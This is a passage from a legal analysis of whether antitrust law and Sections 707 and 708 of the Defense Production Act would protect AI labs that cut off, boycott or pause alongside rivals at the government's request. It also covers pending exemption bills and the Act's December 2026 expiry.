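Under these two precedents, a company needs an agreement with a federal agency that calls for the specific restraint the plaintiff is challenging, and the restraint must carry out a genuine federal policy. A general promise to help the government with AI security would be too vague.

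*Byers* is the decision more generous to defendants. Companies that charged for tax filing had an obvious interest in limiting competition from free services, yet the court treated the limit as part of the government's program. A later plaintiff could argue that this fits poorly with *Otter Tail*, where the company's insistence on the restriction counted against it. Neither appeals decision binds federal courts in California, where many leading labs have their headquarters.

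### Cutting off Lab B's computing

In the first test case, Lab A ends Lab B's computing or model access at the government's request. If the request was only a phone call from a Pentagon official, Lab A has no immunity under *Socony-Vacuum*. Lab A might still win, because Lab B would have to prove monopolization or something similar. The call could help Lab A defend against that claim, because wanting to keep the Pentagon's business is a reason for the cutoff other than protecting a monopoly. A judge might doubt that reason if Lab A had also been trying to take Lab B's customers.

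Suppose instead that Lab A has a Pentagon contract that forbids it to sell computing power to companies on a government list, and the Pentagon puts Lab B on the list. Lab A could rely on *Name.Space*. The court would ask which statute lets the Pentagon control a contractor's commercial customers, since authority to buy computing services does not obviously include authority to decide who else may have them. It would also ask who proposed the clause. If emails showed that Lab A had written it and suggested Lab B for the list, the case would resemble *Otter Tail*.

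Even if Lab A did qualify for the immunity, Lab B could still sue for breach of its computing contract.

### Halting work and boycotting Lab B

The second test case, in which several labs halt some work and boycott Lab B, is riskier because the main element of a claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act is an agreement among competitors, and the labs would have made one. If officials called the meeting and drafted the terms, that would be the sort of encouragement that did not protect the oil companies, and it would also leave a written record of the agreement.

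The labs would be in a stronger legal position if Congress had told a federal agency to arrange a halt and the labs had signed an agreement with that agency. Under *Byers*, a court might then protect the halt. For the boycott to be protected, the agreement would have to provide for it too. If the agreement said only that the signers would stop their own work, punishing Lab B would be the labs' own choice, and the immunity would not cover it.

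*Credit Suisse* would be even less likely to cover the boycott. The labs would have the same problem as the stock exchange in *Silver* unless some agency could hear Lab B's side and reverse the exclusion.

### Whether labs may agree to pause

A joint halt could be illegal even without a boycott. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company would expect to slow or pause its most advanced work if its main competitors verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law may forbid such an arrangement.

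Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and a pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop making and releasing products.

The antitrust risk depends on how much the labs promise one another. Felstead analyzes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work until someone has dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is small because the labs have no agreement. A formal agreement to pause risks automatic condemnation. A middle version has each lab sign a separate contract with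 a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work.

Labs will not trust one another to pause without firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use these measures to prove a conspiracy.

Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so an industry could not argue that competition was too dangerous in its own market.

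Felstead proposes that Congress require developers to stop when their models cross certain thresholds. Each lab would then be obeying the law, and "compliance with a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors." This fits the Supreme Court's rent control decision in *Fisher v. Berkeley*, but the statute would protect only the conduct it requires. Labs that privately agreed to stay paused longer would still be subject to Section 1.

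There are good arguments that the risk is smaller than this suggests. Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient toward pauses triggered by a failed test and monitored by an independent body, because the dangers of advanced AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not buying or selling anything. Judges also hesitate to condemn unfamiliar arrangements automatically. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule against limiting output, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to college football's limits on televised games because sports leagues need some cooperation to exist, though the NCAA still lost. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that existing law gives labs more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

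It is uncertain whether an AI pause would be automatically illegal, since no court has ruled on one. The more serious problem is that even if a lab persuaded a judge to consider its reasons, the judge could still find that safety, the most important one, does not count as a justification.

Felstead adds that legal uncertainty can deter a lab from pausing, however a court would eventually rule. The lab's general counsel has to consider years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general.

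### The request for a waiver

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought this problem to wide attention on September 12, 2026, with an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Sam Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting.

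The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Labs can publish their safety standards, test their own models more carefully and delay their own releases without any exemption. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. An agreement in which each lab promises to delay if the others do is much closer to what Amodei wanted the waiver for, although he asked for protection only for conversations.

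It is less clear who could issue such a waiver. The Justice Department can decline to prosecute, but after *Socony-Vacuum* its approval would not stop a rival or a customer from suing. A waiver would bind private plaintiffs only if a statute authorized it, either a new one or an existing one such as the DPA.

The request met opposition in Congress and the administration. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation while seeking exemptions. The headline of another Law360 article, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, gives the administration's view that the companies wanted protection from competition. Hanley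 and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

Customers also objected. On September 18, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, and asked to represent subscribers nationwide. Huamani reports that they allege the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several labs about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

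The subscribers do not object if each company slows down by itself, or if the companies lobby for regulation or an exemption. The Constitution protects lobbying, and under a line of cases beginning with *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

The companies will probably answer that praising a proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must include facts that make an actual agreement plausible. The subscribers can cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they had an antitrust problem, while the companies can cite it as evidence that they were still waiting for permission. No ruling had been reported as of early December.

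None of the federal protections would help the companies much in this lawsuit, because nobody in the government had directed the alleged slowdown and President Trump had publicly rejected calls to regulate AI. The case shows how quickly private plaintiffs can sue over an apparent agreement, even while federal officials are still discussing what the companies may do.

### The inquiry into competitor collaborations

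The Justice Department and the FTC could make the law clearer without Congress. For more than twenty years they had guidelines explaining how they judged collaborations between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On February 23, 2026, the agencies announced a public inquiry into possible replacements.

Several organizations used the inquiry to ask for guidance on AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted "clear antitrust safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

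Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about antitrust liability affects what companies do. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes Chinese labs' use of "distillation", or training a new model on the answers of a more capable one. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to detect this and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The uncertainty can also hinder the government's own plans. Labs that wanted to give officials more than 30 days with unreleased models might fear falling behind if their competitors didn't do the same, but also fear that agreeing to do it together would lead to a lawsuit.

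For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one was open to an exemption.

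Another respondent, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected to weighing safety against competition at all, because agencies lack the expertise and would soon face demands to do the same for other social goals. The respondent still favored guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. That flexibility is less attractive to a company planning a pause that could last years. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law, as Just Security points out.

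### The Schiff bill and the Latta amendment

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed to go further. In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an exemption as an amendment to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Latta also backed. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill.

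Both texts cover serious dangers, such as AI that helps build biological or nuclear weapons, escapes human control or is acquired by China or another listed country. They differ mainly in how they treat an agreed delay.

| | Schiff bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information or assistance | Exempt if in good faith and exclusively for security | The same |
| Delaying or limiting AI work | Exempts coordination and agreements for this purpose | Exempts exchanging information or assistance to coordinate it |
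| Notice before a delay | To the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | To the Attorney General and the FTC |
| Burden of proof | On the companies | On the companies |
| Government's power to intervene | Can seek an injunction if the companies fail to prove their purpose, or if it shows that the conduct would probably increase overall risk | Can seek an injunction, and can end the exemption by determining that the companies acted in bad faith or in an unreasonably anticompetitive way |

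The Schiff bill plainly covers an agreement to pause. The Latta amendment may cover only the discussions that lead to one, since it exempts the exchange of information and does not mention agreements. The amendment would also leave companies more exposed to a change of administration, because a new Attorney General could decide that a pause the previous one welcomed was unreasonably anticompetitive. It is unclear from the text whether the companies would then owe damages for what they had already done.

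Neither text requires the government to approve a pause before it starts. Companies would only have to give written notice of the danger and the proposed limits, and the public could not obtain that notice through a freedom-of-information request. Just Security, whose authors' organization advised the sponsors of the Schiff bill, argues that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The burden of proof is a substantial safeguard, because the companies would have to show that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had any other purpose. But the secrecy of the notice is a weakness, because an excluded rival might lose business before learning of the arrangement.

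In the second test case, the Schiff bill could protect the labs' decision to halt their own work. The boycott of Lab B is harder to classify. The bill's protection for sharing information expressly does not permit boycotts, but the bill does not repeat this limit for agreed delays. The labs could argue that denying services to Lab B limits the "use" or "development" of dangerous AI. They would have to prove that they denied the services only for security, and Lab B would point out how much they stood to gain.

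The first test case falls outside both proposals. Each requires cooperation between at least two "non-Federal" entities, so neither would protect Lab A if it acted alone in cutting off Lab B at the Pentagon's request.

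## Section 707 of the Defense Production Act: protection for obeying an order

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defense supplies, already gives some protection to a lab acting alone if it is obeying a formal order. Under Section 707, a company does not owe damages or penalties for what it did to comply. This clearly helps a manufacturer that delivers late to a commercial customer because a military order had to come first. Courts have not settled whether Section 707 also covers torts, and Section 708 prevents a company from using it against federal antitrust claims.

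### What the President can order

The relevant ordering powers are in Title I of the Act. One is the power to set priorities, which lets the government require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of other work. Agencies routinely do this by issuing rated orders. Under Commerce Department regulations, a rated order needs a priority rating, a delivery date, an authorized signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the rules. The supplier moves that order ahead of any unrated work that would delay it and passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*.

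The other power is to allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce's regulations allow an official to make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders, to cap how much of something may go to a particular use, or to direct a company to stop one activity and divert its resources to another. Greenspoon and Class write in *Defending the Producers* (2020) that the government had not used this power since the end of the Cold War, except for a standing arrangement that lets the military call on airliners in an emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it again in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

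Congress restricted both powers in Section 101(b). The President may not use them to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without making two findings:

1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
2. The government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without disrupting the material's normal distribution in the civilian market so much that it causes appreciable hardship.

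The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and administrations have interpreted the term generously. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $42 million in DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That money came from Title III, which covers financial incentives, and the government did not order anyone to build anything. But an administration that considers a gas pipeline essential to national defense could easily say the same of a data center.

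Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

### The wording of Section 707

The first sentence of Section 707 (50 U.S.C. § 4557) protects people and companies from liability for "damages or penalties" over anything they did or failed to do, if it resulted "directly or indirectly" from compliance with a rule, regulation or order issued under the Act. This protection applies even if a court later finds the order invalid.

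"Damages or penalties" covers money a company would owe a plaintiff, and presumably fines it would owe a regulator. The phrase does not mention injunctions. A judge is unlikely to order Lab A to disobey a valid federal order, but Lab B could ask the judge to declare the order invalid and then make Lab A restore the service.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" extends the protection beyond the act that the order requires to side effects of obeying it, such as a factory's late delivery to an airline because a rated order forced it to make military parts first. In 1952, Congress widened the protection further by changing "his compliance" to "compliance". A company that misses a deadline because its supplier obeyed a rated order can therefore argue that Section 707 protects it too.

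The word "compliance" limits the protection to what the order requires. A company can still be held liable for anything it does beyond the order, and for obeying the order carelessly if the order left it free to be careful. Courts have decided several cases on this point, and this limit would probably cause an AI lab more trouble than any other part of the sentence.

An order "issued pursuant to" the Act must be based on the DPA, not another law. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic rested on export control regulations, so Section 707 would not have protected the company against claims from customers who lost access to its models. A presidential speech or a White House request is also not an order on any ordinary reading. Commerce's regulations offer the same protection for complying with "an official action", but that phrase also refers to formal steps under the Act, such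 as directives.

The clause on invalid orders is the most valuable part of Section 707 for a company that must act quickly. Without it, a lab that received an order that might be invalid would have to guess how a court would rule years later, and would owe damages if it guessed wrong. The clause lets Lab A obey immediately and leave Lab B to challenge the government. But it covers orders that a court "thereafter" declares invalid, so a lab that kept obeying after the ruling would lose the protection from then on.

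The clause also makes "issued pursuant to" harder to interpret. Strictly speaking, the Act did not authorize an invalid order, so the phrase has to cover some orders that exceed the President's powers. It is unlikely to cover every document that invokes the Act. A judge would probably ask whether the order at least resembled something that Title I allows.

Section 707, at least as worded, is a defense to liability rather than an immunity from suit, because it forbids holding a company liable but not taking it to trial.

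### Eastern Air Lines and informal priorities

The most useful precedent for defendants comes from the Vietnam War. Eastern Air Lines had ordered jets from McDonnell Douglas and its predecessor. About 90 arrived a combined 7,426 days late, and a jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. The manufacturer blamed the delays on the war, because its factories and suppliers had put military work first.

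Officials had secured much of that priority informally, by asking companies to put military orders first, without issuing the formal directives they could have used if companies had refused. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that Section 707 protects a company from claims for breach of contract and that this protection is not limited to formal orders. As Greenspoon and Class recount, the court applied it to an "informal but nonetheless concerted government priorities policy". The court threw out the award and sent the case back for a new trial.

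The decision does not establish that an AI lab would be protected merely for obeying a telephone call from the government, because the informal requests in the case were part of an existing system. Congress had given the President the power to give military aircraft priority, the Pentagon was using that power, and a company that refused a request could expect an order. The court was also deciding a contract dispute, in which it is natural to ask whether the seller really had a choice.

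Officials' requests to AI companies in 2026 were not backed by any such system. When the White House asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, it did not invoke the DPA or claim to need the model's capacity for defense work. If officials had said they would issue a rated order unless OpenAI gave the Pentagon priority, the company would have had a better argument for protection under Section 707.

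The appeals court also described Section 707 as "simply declaratory of the common law", meaning the contract doctrine that excuses a party whose performance has become impossible. That description helped McDonnell Douglas, but later plaintiffs could use it to argue that Section 707 covers only contracts, because impossibility is a contract doctrine. They could also argue that a company cannot claim impossibility if it caused the problem itself, so Section 707 should not protect a lab that lobbied for the order to cut off its rival.

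### Agent Orange and the dispute over torts

Agent Orange was a herbicide that the US military sprayed over Vietnam. Chemical companies made it under government contracts, some of which had DPA ratings. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses they attributed to it, and the companies settled in 1984 for $180 million.

Judge Jack Weinstein, who reviewed the settlement in a federal trial court in New York, considered whether Section 707 would have defeated the veterans' claims. He found only two earlier cases on the section, both about contracts, and thought it probably did not cover most torts. He believed the protection should match the risk the order creates. An order to supply the government first creates a risk of breaking other contracts, and perhaps of injuries from rushed production, but it does not by itself make a product more dangerous. He also thought Congress would have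 been explicit if it had meant to change tort law that much.

Two of the manufacturers, Hercules and the Wm. T. Thompson Company, then asked the government to pay their legal costs and their shares of the settlement, almost $19 million and about $3 million respectively. They argued that by compelling them to make the herbicide to its specifications, the government had implicitly promised to cover their losses. The Supreme Court ruled against them, 6–2, in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Federal law generally bars contracting officers from making such open-ended promises, and Congress had written detailed statutes for the cases in which it wanted to allow them. The Court also said that Section 707 "plainly provides immunity, not indemnity," meaning that it can protect a company from liability but does not require the government to reimburse its losses.

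The two companies never tested that immunity against the veterans because they settled. Even if they had gone to trial and lost, the government would have owed them nothing under Section 707. A lab in the same position should therefore raise Section 707 in the original lawsuit rather than settle in the hope that the agency that issued the order will reimburse it.

The Justice Department had asked the Court to go further and hold that Section 707 protects companies only from customers whose orders are delayed or displaced by government work. The lower court had taken roughly that view, but the justices declined to decide the point. The question remains unsettled thirty years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* (2020) calls it "debated and under-litigated".

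Greenspoon and Class, who defend companies in product liability suits, argue for the broad reading. Section 707 refers to "any act or failure to act" and does not distinguish between contracts and torts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the provision originally referred to contractual liability, and Congress later removed that reference, which suggests that it wanted wider coverage. Fairness also supports the broad reading. When President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators in March 2020, the company had to work outside its usual business and could not reduce the risk of a lawsuit by turning the job down.

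History and practice support the narrow reading. The second sentence of Section 707 forbids companies to discriminate against rated orders, so the section as a whole seems to be about competing customers. In 2020, days before the President invoked the DPA, Health Secretary Alex Azar issued a declaration under a different statute, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, that gave makers of Covid-19 equipment explicit immunity from tort claims. That declaration would have been less urgent if everyone had trusted Section 707 to protect against those claims.

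The broad reading fits the words better, and judges today give more weight to a statute's words than they did in 1984. It probably works best when the tort is the very act the order required. For example, if a valid order requires Lab A to stop serving Lab B, and Lab B sues for interference with its business, Lab B is suing over the compliance itself. It is much harder to argue that Congress meant to excuse an injury that the company could have avoided while still obeying. But a lab can't count on courts accepting the broad reading even in the stronger case, and Lab B would probably cite the Justice Department's 1996 position against it.

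### Harm that the order did not require

Hercules lost another argument about the same herbicide. It had made Agent Orange at a plant in Jacksonville, Arkansas, which Vertac later ran, and the site became badly contaminated. When the federal government sued over the cost of the cleanup, Hercules argued that Section 707 made it immune because it had been filling DPA orders. In *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.* (1995), the federal appeals court in St. Louis rejected that defense and also held that the government was not itself liable for the cleanup.

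The Congressional Research Service cites *Vertac* to show that the protection depends on the facts of each case. The difficulty for Hercules was that an order to deliver herbicide does not dictate how to handle the waste. Waste is an indirect result of making a chemical, so the outcome suggests that judges will read "indirectly" more narrowly than its ordinary meaning.

Tyson Foods tried to show that it had been acting for the government during the Covid-19 pandemic. Workers at its meat plants caught the virus in the spring of 2020, and some died. On April 28, President Trump issued an executive order under the DPA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order let the Agriculture Secretary take action to keep meat plants running, consistent with federal safety guidance, but did not itself require any plant to stay open, although the press widely described it as doing so. The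 Agriculture Department began by negotiating with the companies.

Families of workers at Tyson's pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, sued the company in state court, as did workers and families in Texas. Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court using a statute for defendants acting under a federal officer, and cited the DPA as part of its defense. Two appeals courts ruled against it, in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). The judges found that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open, even strongly, but had not directed it to. In the Iowa case, most of the events the families complained of had also happened before the executive order was issued.

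These decisions concerned which court should hear the cases and did not interpret Section 707. They are still unfavorable to a lab that hopes to rely on government encouragement, because a company that cannot show it was acting under a federal officer will probably have trouble showing that it complied with a federal order. *Glenn* also came from the same appeals court as *Eastern Air Lines*. Even a real order to keep the plants open might not have protected Tyson, because the families accused it of failing to protect its workers, and the executive order contemplated that plants would follow the safety guidance while they operated.

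### Federal antitrust claims

Section 707 will not defeat a claim under the Sherman Act, however courts resolve the dispute over torts. Section 4558(a) of the U.S. Code provides that nothing in the DPA grants immunity from the federal antitrust laws or creates a defense to them, with one exception for certain government-sponsored industry agreements.

Lab A would not necessarily lose, however. A company that cuts off a rival only because a formal order required it to has made no agreement with a competitor, and it can argue that obeying the law is not an attempt to monopolize. A judge would be reluctant to make it choose between prison for disobeying the order and treble damages for obeying it. But Lab A would have to win on the substance of antitrust law, and evidence that it had asked for the order would hurt its case.

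Section 4558(b) defines "antitrust laws" by referring to federal statutes, so this exclusion does not cover claims under a state's antitrust law. A lab could raise Section 707 as a defense to such a claim if the court accepted the broad reading.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

The government has come close to using Title I against an AI lab at least once. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Officials said that if the company did not agree by February 27, they might invoke the DPA to compel it or designate it a supply chain risk.

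Anthropic refused to yield. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated the company as a danger to it. The Pentagon chose the designation over invoking the DPA, so no court had to decide whether the threatened use of the Act was lawful.

The answer would have depended on what the order required. Title I fairly clearly lets the government buy the service Anthropic already sells and have its orders filled first. It is much less clear that the government could demand the same service without the usual terms of use, or a model retrained not to refuse. Commerce's regulations let a supplier reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not supply, and the Pentagon could have answered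 that it was the same product under a different contract.

If the Pentagon had issued the order and Anthropic had obeyed, the company could have raised Section 707 against anyone who later sued over the consequences. If Anthropic had given in to the threat without an order, it would have faced the same lawsuits with no order to cite, and would have had to rely on *Eastern Air Lines*. Section 707 thus has the odd effect of making a company in this position safer if it insists on a formal order before doing what the government wants, even if the government would rather settle the matter quietly.

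The threat concerned what Anthropic would supply to the military. An order aimed at a competitor would raise different problems.

### Allocating computing away from Lab B

Suppose the government wants Lab A to end Lab B's computing service, as in the first test case. The easiest way to do this under Title I is a rated order. The Pentagon orders a large block of data-center capacity from Lab A, which has to take that capacity from another customer. If Lab A takes it from Lab B, Lab B is a displaced customer like Eastern Air Lines, and Section 707 should defeat Lab B's claim for breach of contract.

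Lab B would look for signs that the order was a pretext. Commerce's regulations forbid agencies to use ratings to obtain more than they need, or sooner than they need it. If the Pentagon left the servers idle, Lab B could call the order invalid, but the clause on invalid orders would still protect Lab A from damages for obeying it. Lab B would do better to show that Lab A had a choice. If Lab A had spare capacity, or could have spread the loss among fifty customers but imposed it all on its main competitor, then Lab A's own decision caused at least part of the harm to Lab B.

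The government could also issue an allocation order that directly forbids Lab A to provide computing to Lab B. Title I allows the President to allocate services and facilities, which presumably include data centers, on whatever conditions seem "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and the regulations provide for orders to stop one use in favor of another.

The first of two objections to such an order is the Act's restriction on controlling the civilian market. Computing for AI is scarce enough that a President could probably make the first of the two required findings, but the second requires a defense need for the computing itself. If the aim is to slow Lab B down, the government does not need the capacity it takes away. Officials might answer that a ban on one customer does not control "general distribution", or that rented computing is a service and not a "material".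 Both arguments are reasonable, although the Act defines materials to include some related services.

The other objection is to the order's purpose. Title I exists to get scarce things to the people who need them for defense, which would include moving Lab B's computing to a weapons program. An order meant to leave Lab B with less computing looks more like regulating a company that Congress has not chosen to regulate. Lab B would have a serious case, but it would not be certain to win, because courts usually defer to Presidents on national defense and the wording of Title I is broad.

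Lab A would be fairly well protected in the meantime. An allocation order that names Lab B gives Lab A no choice, so the cutoff plainly results from compliance, and Lab A stays protected even if a court later strikes down the order. The protection covers the contract claim and, on the broad reading, the tort and state antitrust claims. Lab B would keep its Sherman Act claim and could still seek an injunction.

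### Ordering an intrusion

In the third test case, Lab A breaks into Lab B's systems and disables a training run. Title I does not appear to let the President order this, because breaking into a computer does not put one contract ahead of another or distribute a material, service or facility. An official could write a rated order for "cyber services" and attach a target list, but Lab A could reject it because it does not sell intrusions. If Lab A accepted anyway, it would have a weak claim that the government had compelled it.

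A court would very likely hold that an order to commit a federal crime, with no connection to the supply of anything, was not "issued pursuant to" the Act. Read literally, Section 707 might still seem to protect Lab A, because it complied with an order that bore the Act's name and, under the clause on invalid orders, an order's invalidity does not matter. But that reading would let any official with authority to sign a rated order excuse any crime by putting it in a purchase order. No reported decision has addressed the point, probably because nobody has tried it.

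A less extreme version is more plausible. The Pentagon places a valid rated order with Lab A for help defending military networks, and Lab A decides that the best defense is to enter Lab B's servers and shut something down. Because the order did not call for the intrusion, Lab A would be in much the same position as Hercules was with its waste. An email in which an official approved of the idea would not help Lab A unless the official had power under the Act to order the intrusion.

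### The December 11 expiry

All of this depends on Title I being in force, which was in doubt by early December 2026. Congress has always given most of the DPA an expiry date, and has renewed it more than fifty times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), Congress missed the deadline of September 30, 2025, and the powers lapsed until a spending law in November extended them to January 30, 2026. The annual defense authorization act then renewed them until September 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.

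A stopgap spending law moved the DPA's expiration date again. Section 2004 of that law, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full, replaces "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (Smith, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the law on September 2. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that at the end of November, lawmakers were discussing another stopgap that would last until February or March, but had not passed one. Extending government funding does not automatically extend the DPA, so Congress would have to include another provision like Section 2004.

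Section 707 does not expire, because Congress exempted it from the sunset clause. During a lapse, it continues to protect companies that obeyed earlier orders. Haynes Boone explains that companies also continue to perform their existing rated contracts, and that agencies can arguably place new rated orders under existing umbrella contracts. But agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones.

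Section 707's permanent protection does little for a lab that receives its first order during a lapse. Suppose an official sends Lab A an allocation order against Lab B the day after Title I expires. The order is invalid, so Lab A would invoke the clause on invalid orders. Lab B would answer that an official cannot issue an order "pursuant to" a power that no longer exists, and that Lab A's lawyers could have checked the date. Lab B seems to have the stronger argument, though a judge might sympathize with a company that received the order within hours of the deadline.

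A longer renewal would probably come with new conditions. The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 on April 15 to approve the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. It would limit the President's use of Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. As of August 13, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

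The new condition may be less strict than it sounds. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, dozens are in effect at any time, and one of them has concerned malicious cyber activity since 2015. An order against Lab B would have to be linked to one of these emergencies. That requirement would give Lab B another ground for challenging the order, but it would not expose Lab A to damages for obeying it.

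A time limit could matter more to Lab B. A draft amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have barred the President from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, but allowed one extension of up to 180 days. A lab that lost its computing for those eighteen months would be far behind when the order ended.

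## Section 708 of the Defense Production Act: agreements between competitors

Section 708 contains the DPA's one exception to the federal antitrust laws. It lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies, including direct competitors, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits or prosecutions for carrying it out. Officials have to start the process, approve the agreement and supervise what the companies do, whereas the oil companies of 1935 had only officials' encouragement. Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025) explains that the section, unlike most of the Act, does not expire.

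### From a finding to an agreement

The U.S. Code sets out the procedure in 50 U.S.C. § 4558. The main steps are:

1. The President finds that there may be a "direct threat" to the country's defense or to its "preparedness programs".
2. The President may delegate the remaining work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
3. At least ten days before consulting any companies, that official consults the Attorney General and the FTC. The official also needs the Attorney General's approval to begin talking to the companies.
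4. The official chairs meetings to develop the agreement, which the Attorney General and the FTC chair (or their delegates) attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript.
5. The official approves the agreement, certifies in writing that it is necessary, and sends a copy to Congress.
6. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chair, finds in writing that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose. The agreement can take effect once this finding appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
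7. The companies carry out the agreement at meetings that a federal employee attends, and keep records for officials to inspect. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew the certification and the finding.

Most agreements also need a "plan of action", a document that describes how the companies will carry them out. Each plan must also go through steps 5 and 6.

The sponsoring agency must have published rules for such agreements. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued rules in 1981 with the concurrence of several departments, including Defense and Commerce, according to the Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Defense or Commerce Department might therefore be able to sponsor an AI agreement without writing new rules.

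Outsiders may attend the meetings and submit comments, but officials can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets. A rival can challenge that secrecy in the federal trial court in Washington, where the government has to justify it.

The official can skip the ten-day consultation only if an event damages or destroys critical infrastructure and the President personally determines that a specific agreement is necessary to respond. The Attorney General must still make the finding about less anticompetitive alternatives.

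### The antitrust defense

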